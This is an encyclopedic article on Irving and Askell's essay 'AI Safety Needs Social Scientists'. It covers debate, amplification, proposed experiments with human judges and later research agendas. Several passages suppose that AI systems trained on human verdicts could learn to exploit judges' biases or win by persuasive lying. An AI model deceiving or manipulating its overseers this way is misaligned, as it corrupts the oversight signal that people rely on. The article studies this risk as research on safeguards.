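# "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists": Irving and Askell's 2019 essay and its reception

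## The essay's argument that alignment depends on human judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who both worked at the AI company OpenAI. Distill, an online machine learning journal, published it on 19 February 2019. The essay is about AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Many alignment methods train a system on human judgements of its behaviour. Irving and Askell argue that nobody can trust these methods until someone has tested how well people judge. They ask social scientists to design the tests and propose starting immediately, with people playing the part of AI systems that did not yet exist.

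Askell, a philosopher, presented the work at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, in 2018. According to the Future of Life Institute's booklet of conference biographies, *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), she was working on how to find and train good judges. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati led a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which OpenAI researchers helped organise. According to OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the group continued to meet, and the company planned to hire social scientists to work on the problem full time.

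### Learning values from answers

The argument starts from the difficulty of writing values down. In her talk, Askell used the example of the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking their hand breaks the rule, but pushing them out of the path of a car does not. Almost anyone can tell these cases apart, but a programmer would have to spell out what counts as harm and what justifies it for every situation the system might encounter. Rules about values also depend on facts. A rule that mentions gender needs a model that recognises gender, and Irving and Askell cite work by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men misclassified black women up to 34% of the time.

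An AI system has to learn values from examples. Researchers ask people many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, train a model to predict the answers, and then train the system to act in ways the model rates highly. By 2019 this method had worked for Atari games and simple robotics tasks.

If people always answered accurately, only the machine-learning problems would remain. Irving and Askell give four reasons why people do not. They have biases, such as favouring their own group. They lack knowledge, and deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may take both medicine and law. Their cognitive capacity is limited, so no one can work out the best transit system for a city in their head. Finally, the correct answer sometimes depends on a community. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. Earlier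 players can reveal the local norm if asked how much the second player *should* return, but not if asked how much most players *do* return.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had already observed in *AI safety via debate* that a system that learns from human answers cannot improve on them, except by removing unsystematic errors. Random errors cancel out over a large sample, but systematic errors, which lean in a consistent direction, remain however much data is collected, and the model learns them as if they were true.

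Irving and Askell therefore define the target as the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge to hand and unlimited time to think, rather than what people say when asked. They call this reflective equilibrium, but they use the term loosely. In John Rawls's method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person adjusts both their moral judgements and their general principles until the two agree. Irving and Askell leave out the principles. Rawls also allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically during the process, and this applies to Irving and Askell's version too. If so, the answer after reflection may be very different from today's answer, so today's answer can't be used to check it.

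Irving and Askell concede that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They quote Robert Sugden's criticism of the picture of a person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such inner agent, removing the errors may leave no one to give the corrected answer. They take this as one more reason to run experiments. This is partly fair, since experiments can show whether judges reach answers already known to be right, but not whether judges have reached an equilibrium that may not exist.

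### Debate

Debate is a training method meant to get closer to the reflective answer than direct questions can. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, as they train systems to play Go. The training rewards truth only through the judge's verdict, so Irving and Askell rest the method on the hypothesis that optimal play "results in true, useful answers to questions". In 2018, Irving and colleagues had stated the underlying assumption more bluntly, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and said that whether this is true is an empirical question.

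Their standard example is where to go on holiday. Red proposes Alaska and Blue proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Blue. Red points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Blue replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, and Bali wins.

The two sides left out many possible arguments. Red might have said that Bali is too hot, Blue that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Red that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Blue that it is January. All the possible exchanges form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and the real reason for preferring Bali is the whole tree. But if Red is good at predicting which arguments will succeed, Red chose the passport argument because it looked like the best chance, so its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals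 is stronger by watching a single game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

Red predicts what will persuade the particular judge, so a well-chosen path through the debate indicates what that judge would conclude after hearing every argument. Whether that conclusion is true depends on the judge.

The theoretical case for debate has the same gap. Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a fast algorithm *H* and asked which problems the game could then solve. If *H* answers a question *q* alone, it can solve the class of problems called P. If one debater offers an answer *x* and *H* only checks it, the class grows to NP. If an opponent can then reply *y*, the first debater wins only if some *x* holds up against every *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem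 in PSPACE, including how to play turn-limited Go perfectly.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can decide hard problems. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The theorem states that for each such problem one can choose a judge with which debate works, but that choice isn't available when the judges are people.

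The 2018 paper's one reported experiment had no human judge either. The judge was a neural network that learned to identify handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns picking the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of games if the lying program had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. The rule changed the win rate by more than fourteen points even though no human weakness was involved.

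### Amplification

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand another method, amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out in full. In amplification, a person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. This makes it a better assistant, so the person and the copies can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The model answers at random at the start, so the person does all the work, but later the person mostly coordinates.

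A person choosing between two designs for a public transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost divides further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To combine the answers, the person has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh one group of passengers against another. The model learns these values only from how the person combines the answers, so it also learns the person's errors.

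Amplification thus depends on human reasoning both to split a task and to recombine the results. Its key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that the improvement can be small, since even a 10% gain gives the model something to learn from, and that human organisations often outperform individuals. They did not test the assumption in their experiments, which used five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-coded program in place of the person. They say the results do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

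The research organisation Ought set up its *Factored Cognition* project to study whether people can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who do not know the whole problem. Irving and Askell cite the project as a sign that the human side of the research had begun. The work was still at an early stage in July 2018, when Ought (2018) reported only informal experiments with single users and was planning one with about five participants. Ought later built a research assistant, Elicit, which it describes as an implementation of factored cognition.

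### Helping the judge or exploiting the judge

The central step in the essay's argument is that debate amplifies both the strengths and the weaknesses of its judge. Following an argument is easier than inventing one, so debate can help a judge reach conclusions the judge could not have worked out alone. An honest debater can point out important facts that some judges could verify but would never have found themselves. A biased judge may drop the bias once a debater points it out, but a debater can also win by appealing to it. If the judge welcomes bad evidence and will not listen to an explanation of why it is bad, the honest debater has no winning reply, and training will produce a system that is very good at exploiting this judge.

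Irving and Askell conclude from this that debate improves on its judges' own judgment when they are above some level of ability, and makes their errors worse when they are below it. This can be called the threshold model. The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues had already described a threshold of judge performance beyond which only the debaters' capacity limits the method in practice. Askell's talk added the idea of "negative amplification" for people below the threshold.

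Irving and Askell call this threshold model "only intuition". They note that the region between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also do not know which side of the threshold people are on. Condorcet's jury theorem, which the essay mentions in passing as a way to pool judges, proves a similar threshold for majority votes among independent voters, at 50% individual accuracy. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The theorem does not apply to judges who share a bias, because their errors are not independent, and no one has derived a comparable threshold for debate.

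Irving and Askell suggest that the system can fall back on doing nothing when judges are too weak for a question. They grant that this fails when a car's brakes have failed and the driver must swerve left or right. For long-term safety, they believe that inaction is usually available and "hopefully safe", because it matches a world without powerful AI. That comparison suits a decision about whether to begin something much better than it suits a system that already runs a power grid, since people would by then depend on the system. The fallback also requires the system to recognise when it does not know enough, and in debate this too depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. They conceded that designers might not notice cases where a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent could not win by pointing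 this out.

### Superjudges

Even if ordinary people fall below the threshold, some people may not. Irving and Askell look to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the research wing of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events. Each year the project labelled the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stayed highly accurate year after year, although one would expect many of them to have been lucky and to slip back towards the average. Teamwork and training in probabilistic reasoning helped forecasters in general. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated their forecasts. An earlier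 study from the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

Irving and Askell hope to discover and create "superjudges" in the same way. The forecasting project is an encouraging precedent because it suggests that skill at a difficult kind of judgement can be real, stable and to some extent teachable. But the project could identify its best forecasters because it could score every forecast once the outcome was known, and debate is meant for questions where no answer is known independently of the debate. Irving and Askell recognise this and propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. That helps only if skill on those questions carries over to the others. Skill at forecasting also may not carry over to judging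 debates, because a trained debater chooses its arguments to win over the judge, while nobody selects world events to fool forecasters.

### Whether the work needs social scientists

The essay draws two conclusions. The first, that how well people judge debates was an open empirical question in 2019, is the better supported. The judge was an algorithm in the complexity theorem, a neural network in the digit experiment, and a hand-coded program in the amplification experiments. Without experiments on people, one can argue plausibly that they would judge well or that they would judge badly. The point also applies to any other method that learns goals from people, including methods that infer what people want from how they act, since these must make some assumption about how people go wrong.

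The claim that social scientists should settle the question needs a further premise about who has the skills. Irving and Askell state that most safety researchers concentrate on machine learning, which they do not consider sufficient background. They add that their own inexperience outside the field keeps them from specifying all the experiments they need. Askell told her London audience that philosophy, too, is less useful for running such experiments than people may think. These gaps are a good reason to bring in people who know how to run experiments on human subjects. Social scientists are the obvious candidates, but not the only ones. The essay's main technique, in which a person plays the part of a machine, comes from research on human-computer interaction, a field that is partly computer science.

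Irving and Askell also describe their aim as engineering rather than science. Most social scientists want findings that hold for people in everyday life, but an alignment team can choose its judges, train them and dismiss the bad ones. Existing findings about the general public may therefore transfer less well than skill in experimental design, which machine-learning researchers can learn or get by working with people who have it. The argument shows that AI safety needs this expertise, which is somewhat less than the title claims if it means that AI safety needs professional social scientists.

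## The proposed experiments, with people in place of AI debaters

In 2019, language models could not yet sustain an argument in ordinary English, so nobody could test human judges on the AI debates that alignment would need. Researchers had tried debate only on toy problems such as the digit game. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes human-only debate, in which two people stand in for the AI debaters and a third person judges. The experiment contains no machine learning, so anyone trained to run studies on people can run it. Irving and Askell planned to apply the lessons to AI debaters once these were good enough.

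The proposed experiments adapt the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction. A participant uses what looks like a computer program while a hidden experimenter supplies its responses, so designers can see how people would use the program before it exists. Irving and Askell cite a 1983 paper by J. F. Kelley on programs that accept ordinary language. They drop the secrecy, so their judges know the debaters are people.

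Each experiment tests whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. Suppose an experimenter recruits pairs of debaters at random, tells one of each pair to lie, and finds that the honest side wins 80 debates out of 100. The result may only reflect the liars' inexperience, because most people have little practice at defending a false claim against an informed opponent. An AI system trained on the verdicts would try a great many lies and keep the ones that worked. Experimenters therefore have to train their debaters first, let them practise against each other and keep those who win most often. One lie that reliably wins would then show that honesty is not the best strategy with that judge, but even a long run of honest wins would not rule out a better lie that these debaters did not find.

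### Choosing a question to debate

Irving and Askell list nine criteria for a good task. The experimenters must know the true answer, or they cannot score the verdict. Other criteria keep the honest side from winning too easily. The false answer must be plausible, and the judge must not know the right one in advance. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise the experimenter could just ask the judge. The complete argument must be too long to fit into the debate, because the opponent's replies make no difference if one side can write out a full proof.

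The judge also needs some facts to check, because if two debaters argue about a coin toss only they have seen, the judge can only guess. A sixth criterion rules out "tells", signs that give away human liars, such as a change in tone of voice or a pause to invent something. An honest debater who wins because the liar hesitated wins for a reason that would not apply to an AI system.

The experiments need enough questions, debaters and judges to give statistically meaningful results. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), it takes about 200 independent verdicts to show that judges who are right 60% of the time are doing better than chance. Showing that a new rule raises their accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 verdicts under each rule. The last two criteria, which Irving and Askell treat as desirable rather than necessary, are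 that the task should test a known bias and that it should resemble the questions people will want AI to answer.

Several of these criteria conflict. Questions with known answers tend to be easy, but the questions should also have plausible false answers, which make them hard. Askell pointed out in her 2018 talk that requiring debaters to know more reduces the number available, which limits the data. Tests of bias often involve subjects on which people disagree, so the true answer is uncertain. Irving and Askell suggest a partial solution based on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. Experimenters could therefore test whether debate reduces the effect of the name without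 knowing the right answer for any résumé.

Simple gambles have the opposite problem. One example is a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. The gamble pays $2.20 on average, so a judge who cares only about the average can settle the question with one line of arithmetic, and a dishonest debater has nothing to argue.

Irving and Askell had tried two kinds of task informally. The table shows how each fares against the criteria.

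| Criterion | Single-pixel image debate | Expert debate with a lay judge |
|---|---|---|
| True answer known | Yes, both debaters see the image | Only as far as experts agree |
| False answer plausible | Yes, the judge sees almost nothing | Depends on how well the expert lies |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Yes | Yes |
| Full argument too long for the debate | Yes, it involves the whole image | Usually |
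| Some facts the judge can check | One pixel from each debater | Short quotations from Wikipedia |
| No tells | No, the judge can easily force them | Partly, if judges read a transcript |
| Enough data | Unlimited images | Suitable experts are scarce |
| Tests a known bias | No | Possible with the right subject |
| Realistic | No | Yes |

### Cat or dog

In the single-pixel game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They can draw rectangles on the image and describe what is inside, but the judge sees only the outlines. At the end, each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be false.

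In the published example, the picture shows a puppy. Red marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks a smaller part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. Red answers that if this were a cat's ear, part of the head would be next to it, but there is only brick. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red then marks a rectangle where the edge of the bricks would have to cross the animal if that were true, and says the whole rectangle is one colour. Checking a single pixel could now expose a lie, so Blue resigns.

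The honest debater won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge can ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details of the image as possible. The honest player can read details off the picture, while the liar has to quickly invent consistent details of a cat that isn't there. An AI system might do this easily, so they decided against a full experiment until someone had designed it more carefully.

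### Experts before a lay judge

For a more realistic test, two experts debate a question in their own field before someone who knows nothing about that field. It could be physics or law, or even football or local customs. Experts are not always good at this kind of debate, because few outside law, politics and philosophy have practised building a coherent false story.

The first expert debate was on a question in theoretical computer science: whether P and BPP are probably equal, as most theorists believe. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve reasonably fast. BPP is the class that a computer can solve about as fast if it can toss coins and is allowed a small chance of error. The debaters could point to a snippet of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. To avoid tells, they wrote almost the whole transcript without input from the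 layperson in the room, then showed it to other lay judges.

The liar convinced even the layperson who had been present, because this judge had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but did not know about it. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout and again showed the finished transcript to other people. This brings back some risk of tells, since the transcript includes the first judge's questions, which may influence later readers.

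### The quantum debate

The second debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether a circuit made of "and", "or" and "not" gates has some setting of its *n* inputs that makes the output true. Checking every setting takes up to 2^*n* steps. Red, the liar, claimed a quantum computer needs only about *n*² steps. Blue claimed it probably needs at least 2^(*cn*), with *c* between 1/10 and 1/2. For 100 inputs, Red's figure is 10,000 steps, while Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, takes about 2^(*n*/2), or roughly a million billion.

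Blue's answer was unproven expert opinion. A proof shows that no quantum algorithm beats Grover's if it can only run the circuit and observe the output. An algorithm that examines the gates might do better. Red went further than necessary and claimed that *n*² steps suffice even without looking at the gates, which the proof rules out. The judge could have heard about that proof but chose to hear Red's algorithm.

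Red called it Shor's algorithm, which is actually a quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. In Red's version, the computer starts with every input at zero and lets the state spread slowly to other settings. It keeps checking that the state is either all zeros or a solution. A quantum system that is checked often enough tends to stay where it is, so Red argued that the state can never drift to a wrong setting and must end up at a solution about half the time. Blue objected that if the only solution is all ones, the checks will hold the state at all zeros. Red replied that intuitions from classical physics are unreliable. After several more exchanges, the judge admitted that much of this was "over my head" and asked the debaters to settle on one simple claim or piece of evidence.

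Blue then used the one Wikipedia sentence that each debater was allowed to quote. A quantum state assigns each setting a number called an amplitude, and the probability of observing that setting is the square of its amplitude, so the squares must add up to one. If the solution has amplitude *α*, the all-zeros setting has √(1 − *α*²). According to Red, each step multiplies the solution's amplitude by 1 + *ε*/*n*, where *ε* is a small constant, and lowers the all-zeros setting's amplitude by the amount the solution's amplitude gained.

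If *α* = 0.1 and *ε*/*n* = 0.01, the amplitudes start at 0.1 and about 0.99499, and their squares add up to one. After one step, the solution's amplitude is 0.101. Blue wrote that the other amplitude also rises by 0.001, to about 0.99599, which would make the squares add up to about 1.0022. Red had described a fall, to about 0.99399, which would make them add up to about 0.9982. Neither total is one, so Blue's objection holds even though Blue got the sign wrong. Red answered that the computer measures the state after each step and rescales the amplitudes. Blue replied that the contradiction arises before the measurement, and the debate ended there.

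Every judge correctly picked Blue. Irving and Askell present the transcript as an illustration, not data, and it is weak evidence for the new format because the question had changed along with the rules. Red corrected Blue's wrong running time for Grover's algorithm but did not challenge Blue's later sign error. A more skilful liar might have used the sign error to make the decisive argument look careless, and a lay judge would have struggled to tell that the mistake did not matter.

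### What the 2026 result changes

Seven years later, part of the expert opinion behind Blue's answer turned out to be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition in the formula involves at most three variables, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. An internal Claude model found the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) without human input, and the algorithm runs on an ordinary computer. In the new bound, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Lance Fortnow gives the exponent as roughly *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*) in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

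A 3-SAT formula is a simple kind of circuit, and a quantum computer can run any ordinary algorithm, so Blue's estimate is false for 3-SAT. But the debate was about circuits in general, and the result does not refute Blue's estimate for those. To use the new algorithm on a circuit, one must first translate the circuit into 3-SAT. The standard translation, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) use in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* to convert longer conditions, adds a variable for every gate, so the running time depends on the number of gates as well as inputs. The algorithm still beats Blue's estimate if the number of gates is proportional to *n*, but it loses this advantage with about *n* log *n* gates. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several network problems whose natural translation needs about *n* log *n* variables.

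The result does not support Red's claim, because the new running time is nowhere near *n*² and the flaw in Red's algorithm has nothing to do with 3-SAT. The result matters more for the first of the nine criteria. Irving and Askell accept expert agreement as an approximation of truth that is good enough for informative experiments. But if they had asked in 2019 whether 3-SAT takes exponential time, they might well have marked the wrong debater as honest.

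### Seven questions for social scientists

Irving and Askell list seven questions that experiments should answer. Four are about individual judges:

- How well does an untrained person judge?
- Can tests pick out the good judges?
- Does skill in one subject carry over to others?
- Does training help, for example practice or lessons in mapping arguments?

The search for superjudges also depends on whether skill at judging debates carries over from one field to another. Irving and Askell note that expert knowledge often fails to transfer between fields, but they hope that the ability to weigh an argument might transfer.

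The experiments could also test which kinds of question people answer well and which rules make a debate easier to judge. Calm, factual statements might be easier to judge than emotional ones, but Irving and Askell allow that the opposite could be true.

The seventh is whether groups judge better than individuals. Condorcet's theorem predicts a smaller effect for a panel of 11 than for 101 voters. If each of the 11 judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. The theorem requires judges to be independent, and the P and BPP debate shows why they may not be. If a transcript leads all 11 readers to misunderstand the question in the same way, their vote is no more reliable than one reader's judgment. Irving and Askell also suggest testing group discussion, which might correct a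 shared mistake that voting cannot.

### Reasons for optimism and worry

Apart from the freedom to choose and train judges, Irving and Askell's main reason for optimism is that experiments can be useful without proving that debate works. An experimenter may not be able to show that a format will be reliable with advanced AI, but could still show that it is better than another, and they think such a comparison is more likely to hold up later. However, in their pixel game, a rule that makes both sides list details for 15 seconds would compare very well with other formats when the liars are human, but might be useless against an AI system that lies fluently. A comparison is only likely to last if the better format works for a reason that does not depend on the debaters being human.

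They also argue that failures would be valuable, because researchers could turn to other methods or press for policies that slow dangerous development. Since they expect alignment to get harder as systems improve, they find a failure with human debaters more convincing than a success. That reasoning holds when a skilled liar beats a competent honest debater, but not in the P and BPP debate, where the honest side lost over a misunderstanding that one question from the judge could have cleared up. Experimenters need to know why a debate failed before they give up on the method.

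Irving and Askell worry most about a false success, where debate appears to work but does not. The most likely cause is debaters who lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying. Training better liars is slow, and a change of task may mean starting again with new debaters. Even well-trained people are only a stand-in for future AI systems, which may find arguments that no person would. Irving and Askell call this problem fundamental, but take some comfort in knowing that the judges will still be human, however the algorithms change.

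The last worry is how much human labour it would take to train an advanced system with debate. Irving and Askell cannot rule out needing tens of millions of short interactions with thousands or tens of thousands of people. The instructions for the quantum debate gave judges 15 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, ten million verdicts would take 2.5 million hours, a year's full-time work for about 1,250 people. Shorter debates would reduce the hours, but strict selection would make it harder to find enough judges. If only the best 2% of candidates qualified, the share that the Good Judgment Project labelled superforecasters, a developer would have to test more than 60,000 people to find 1,250 judges.

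## How researchers and institutions responded

Irving and Askell's programme gained institutional backing in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set up a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project and gave cognitive science its own section in the fund's research agenda. That section, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, lists eight problems in human supervision "inspired by the initial thinking from Irving and Askell". Irving was AISI's chief scientist, so the endorsement is not independent. Other readers objected that the programme leaves out society, that results obtained with people will not carry over to AI, and that the field has little work for most social scientists.

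### What the AI Security Institute wants to test

UK AISI starts from a more general case than debate. People rate the text, code or actions of a model that knows more than they do, and developers train the model on those ratings. Weaker AI systems may help the raters. The institute assumes that the quality of each output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can judge it immediately. The task is then to find rules under which fallible raters still produce a good training signal.

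Several of the eight problems repeat the essay's questions. AISI asks whether it helps to pool many people's ratings and whether raters do better if they can talk first, as Irving and Askell had asked about groups of judges. Another problem is whether people can tell which side of a debate is right when one copy of a strong model points out the flaws in another copy's argument. AISI also asks whether raters should have more time, even though slower ratings mean less training data, and whether it helps to let them question the model.

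One idea is to give more weight to confident raters. Suppose three people judge independently, one of them right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. A majority vote is right about 79% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. If each person's confidence matched their accuracy, the best weighting would always follow the first judge and be right 90% of the time. But if the weaker judges are more confident, weighting by confidence makes the result worse, so someone has to measure how closely confidence matches accuracy.

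The list leaves out the essay's search for superjudges. None of the eight problems is about finding good judges, training them, or checking whether their skill carries over between subjects.

Some of the additions reflect progress in AI since 2019. Raters can now have AI assistants, and UK AISI asks whether people ignore good advice from them or follow bad advice uncritically. Laypeople also judge experts partly by their tone and confidence, human cues that Irving and Askell had tried to keep out of their experiments. AISI asks whether AI models give off similar signals, which researchers might detect by examining a model's internal workings.

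The institute also calls for experiments in the style of the essay to test methods of scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI work correctly when it exceeds what a person can check unaided. People can stand in for language models where the models cannot yet carry out a method. AISI suggests starting with small trials to improve the experimental design. It also wants researchers to try a newer debate protocol from Irving and colleagues with human participants, and to check whether small changes to the input can reverse a result. If rewording a question changes the verdict, a skilled debater can win through wording alone. AISI knows of no earlier work on this.

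### The fund

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 grants in its first round. The institute lists cognitive science among the fields it funded but doesn't give the amount. The three projects described in the announcement are an AI system designed to be safe, an economic theory of incentives for AI, and a way to make training more predictable. None of them centres on experiments with human judges, so it is hard to tell how much of the £27 million went to the research the essay proposed.

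The funding may also have been a one-off. AISI expected to open another round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does plan other academic grants.

### Alignment as "a human problem"

Irving returned to the essay's argument as one of five authors of *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), with Konstantinos Voudouris, Xavier Roberts-Gaal, Marie Buhl and Christopher Summerfield. They argue that alignment is largely a human problem and that the cognitive and social sciences have a major part in solving it. They name five bottlenecks:

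- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People hold different values and disagree about them.
- A person can watch and rate only so much.
- People are not very good at reasoning about counterfactuals, events that did not happen.
- People cannot check work that takes expertise they lack.

The essay already listed bias, lack of expertise and limited cognitive capacity as reasons why people answer badly. Limited capacity then meant that some questions are too complicated for one person. By 2026 volume was also a problem, because AI systems produce more behaviour than people can watch. AISI's agenda says that human auditors find it hard to stay alert for the rare failure when nearly everything they see is fine.

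The essay did not list counterfactual reasoning separately. Judging an action means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. A rater who sees an AI agent's plan succeed does not see whether another plan would have been cheaper or safer.

The main difference between the two arguments is that in 2019 Irving and Askell asked whether people could judge systems that did not exist yet, while in 2026 Voudouris and colleagues write about systems to which people already delegate consequential tasks. Human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the training data to overseeing the system in use. Voudouris and colleagues take the weaknesses of human supervisors as given and ask how to strengthen the signal those supervisors provide. They also make the social science point that delegating to people is tolerably safe because norms and institutions constrain them,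 and that nothing comparable yet constrains AI.

One complaint had hardly changed by 2026. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a half-day workshop at that year's Cognitive Science Society meeting, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others cite the essay and write that their field has had a "limited role" in shaping frontier AI. They also call the cognitive and social properties of human judgements "strikingly under-examined". They have an interest in making the gap look large, since they are recruiting people to fill it. Still, they would have had little reason to issue "a call to arms" if the essay had already brought many cognitive scientists into alignment.

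### The case for theory first

Irving's own later work is the best reply to the call for more human experiments. He led teams at OpenAI and then at DeepMind before joining AISI, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he announced that he was leaving AISI to start a nonprofit. Askell moved to Anthropic, where she has worked on the character of its Claude models.

Irving's nonprofit launched in 2026 as Sequent and soon changed its name to Resolution. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), its founders argue that current experiments at AI companies will not give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before it is trained. They want principled reasons to expect a system that behaves well in tests to behave well elsewhere, and they write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Their research areas include debate, learning theory and game theory,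 but do not include experiments on human judges.

They also point to a way debate could fail that human-only debate cannot reveal. Even if honesty is the best strategy before a given judge, debate is useless if training never leads the AI debaters to that strategy. Human debaters can help show which strategy wins, but not which one a training algorithm will find.

Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even if people judged every debate well, they would still have difficulty combining many research results into one assessment of an AI system's safety. Someone has to make that assessment before the system is deployed, and debate has no good way to handle results that share the same errors. Suppose each of ten tests has an even chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times,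 but if they share the same blind spot, all ten will miss it half the time. A judge who mistakes the second case for the first will be far too confident in the assessment, even after reading each result correctly.

These are good reasons not to rely on human experiments alone. But any theorem about debate has to assume something about the judge, and only experiments can show whether people meet that assumption. Irving still supports studying people too, since he put his name to the call for research on human supervision the same year he founded Resolution.

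### Whether the programme leaves out the social

A social scientist who commented on the essay online agreed with its title but thought the programme looked more like cognitive science than social science. In this reader's view, Irving and Askell treat human values as a set of decision rules common to the species, an idea that anthropologists and sociologists broadly reject. People form ethical judgements in a particular place and period, through dealing with the world and with each other, and an experiment with one judge and two debaters removes most of that context.

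The reader warned that results averaged across cultures might not represent any of them. In the essay's trust game, for instance, if one community expected the second player to return half the money and another expected all of it, a model that learned to return three quarters would be wrong for both.

The same reader compared debate to Kleros, an online system for settling disputes that rewards jurors for voting with the majority. The reader argued that an AI system trained on verdicts, like those jurors, learns to predict what other people will decide, which is not the same as making an ethical decision. A self-driving car, for example, might learn to crash in whichever way costs its owner least in damages. Its choices would incidentally match local morality wherever the law does. Irving and Askell propose finding better judges, but this critic thought that would only make the system better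 at predicting decisions.

Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss made a related complaint about method in *AI's social sciences deficit* (2019), a comment in Nature Machine Intelligence that cites the essay. They observed that technologists were turning to social scientists for help with bias, safety and human values, and urged them to use the whole range of social science, including qualitative methods. They considered it misguided to frame social issues only in quantitative terms, as things to measure in "abstract lab situations or thought experiments".

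Irving and Askell's own trials support the case for qualitative work. In the debate on the complexity classes P and BPP, a tally of verdicts would have shown only that the liar won. An interviewer is more likely than a statistician to discover the misunderstanding that led to that result.

Irving and Askell do answer the objection about values. They openly set aside the problem of how to combine different people's values, and they use the trust game because norms vary between communities. This is reasonable for factual questions, since whether a passport will arrive in time does not depend on the judge's culture. It is much less convincing for questions of value, because whoever chooses the judges also chooses the values. A developer might select superjudges for their accuracy on questions with known answers, end up with people of similar education and background, and train a system on that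 group's idea of fairness. Irving and Askell also leave unanswered the critic's deeper claim that individual judgement is social from the start. If it is true, researchers cannot study individuals first and add society later.

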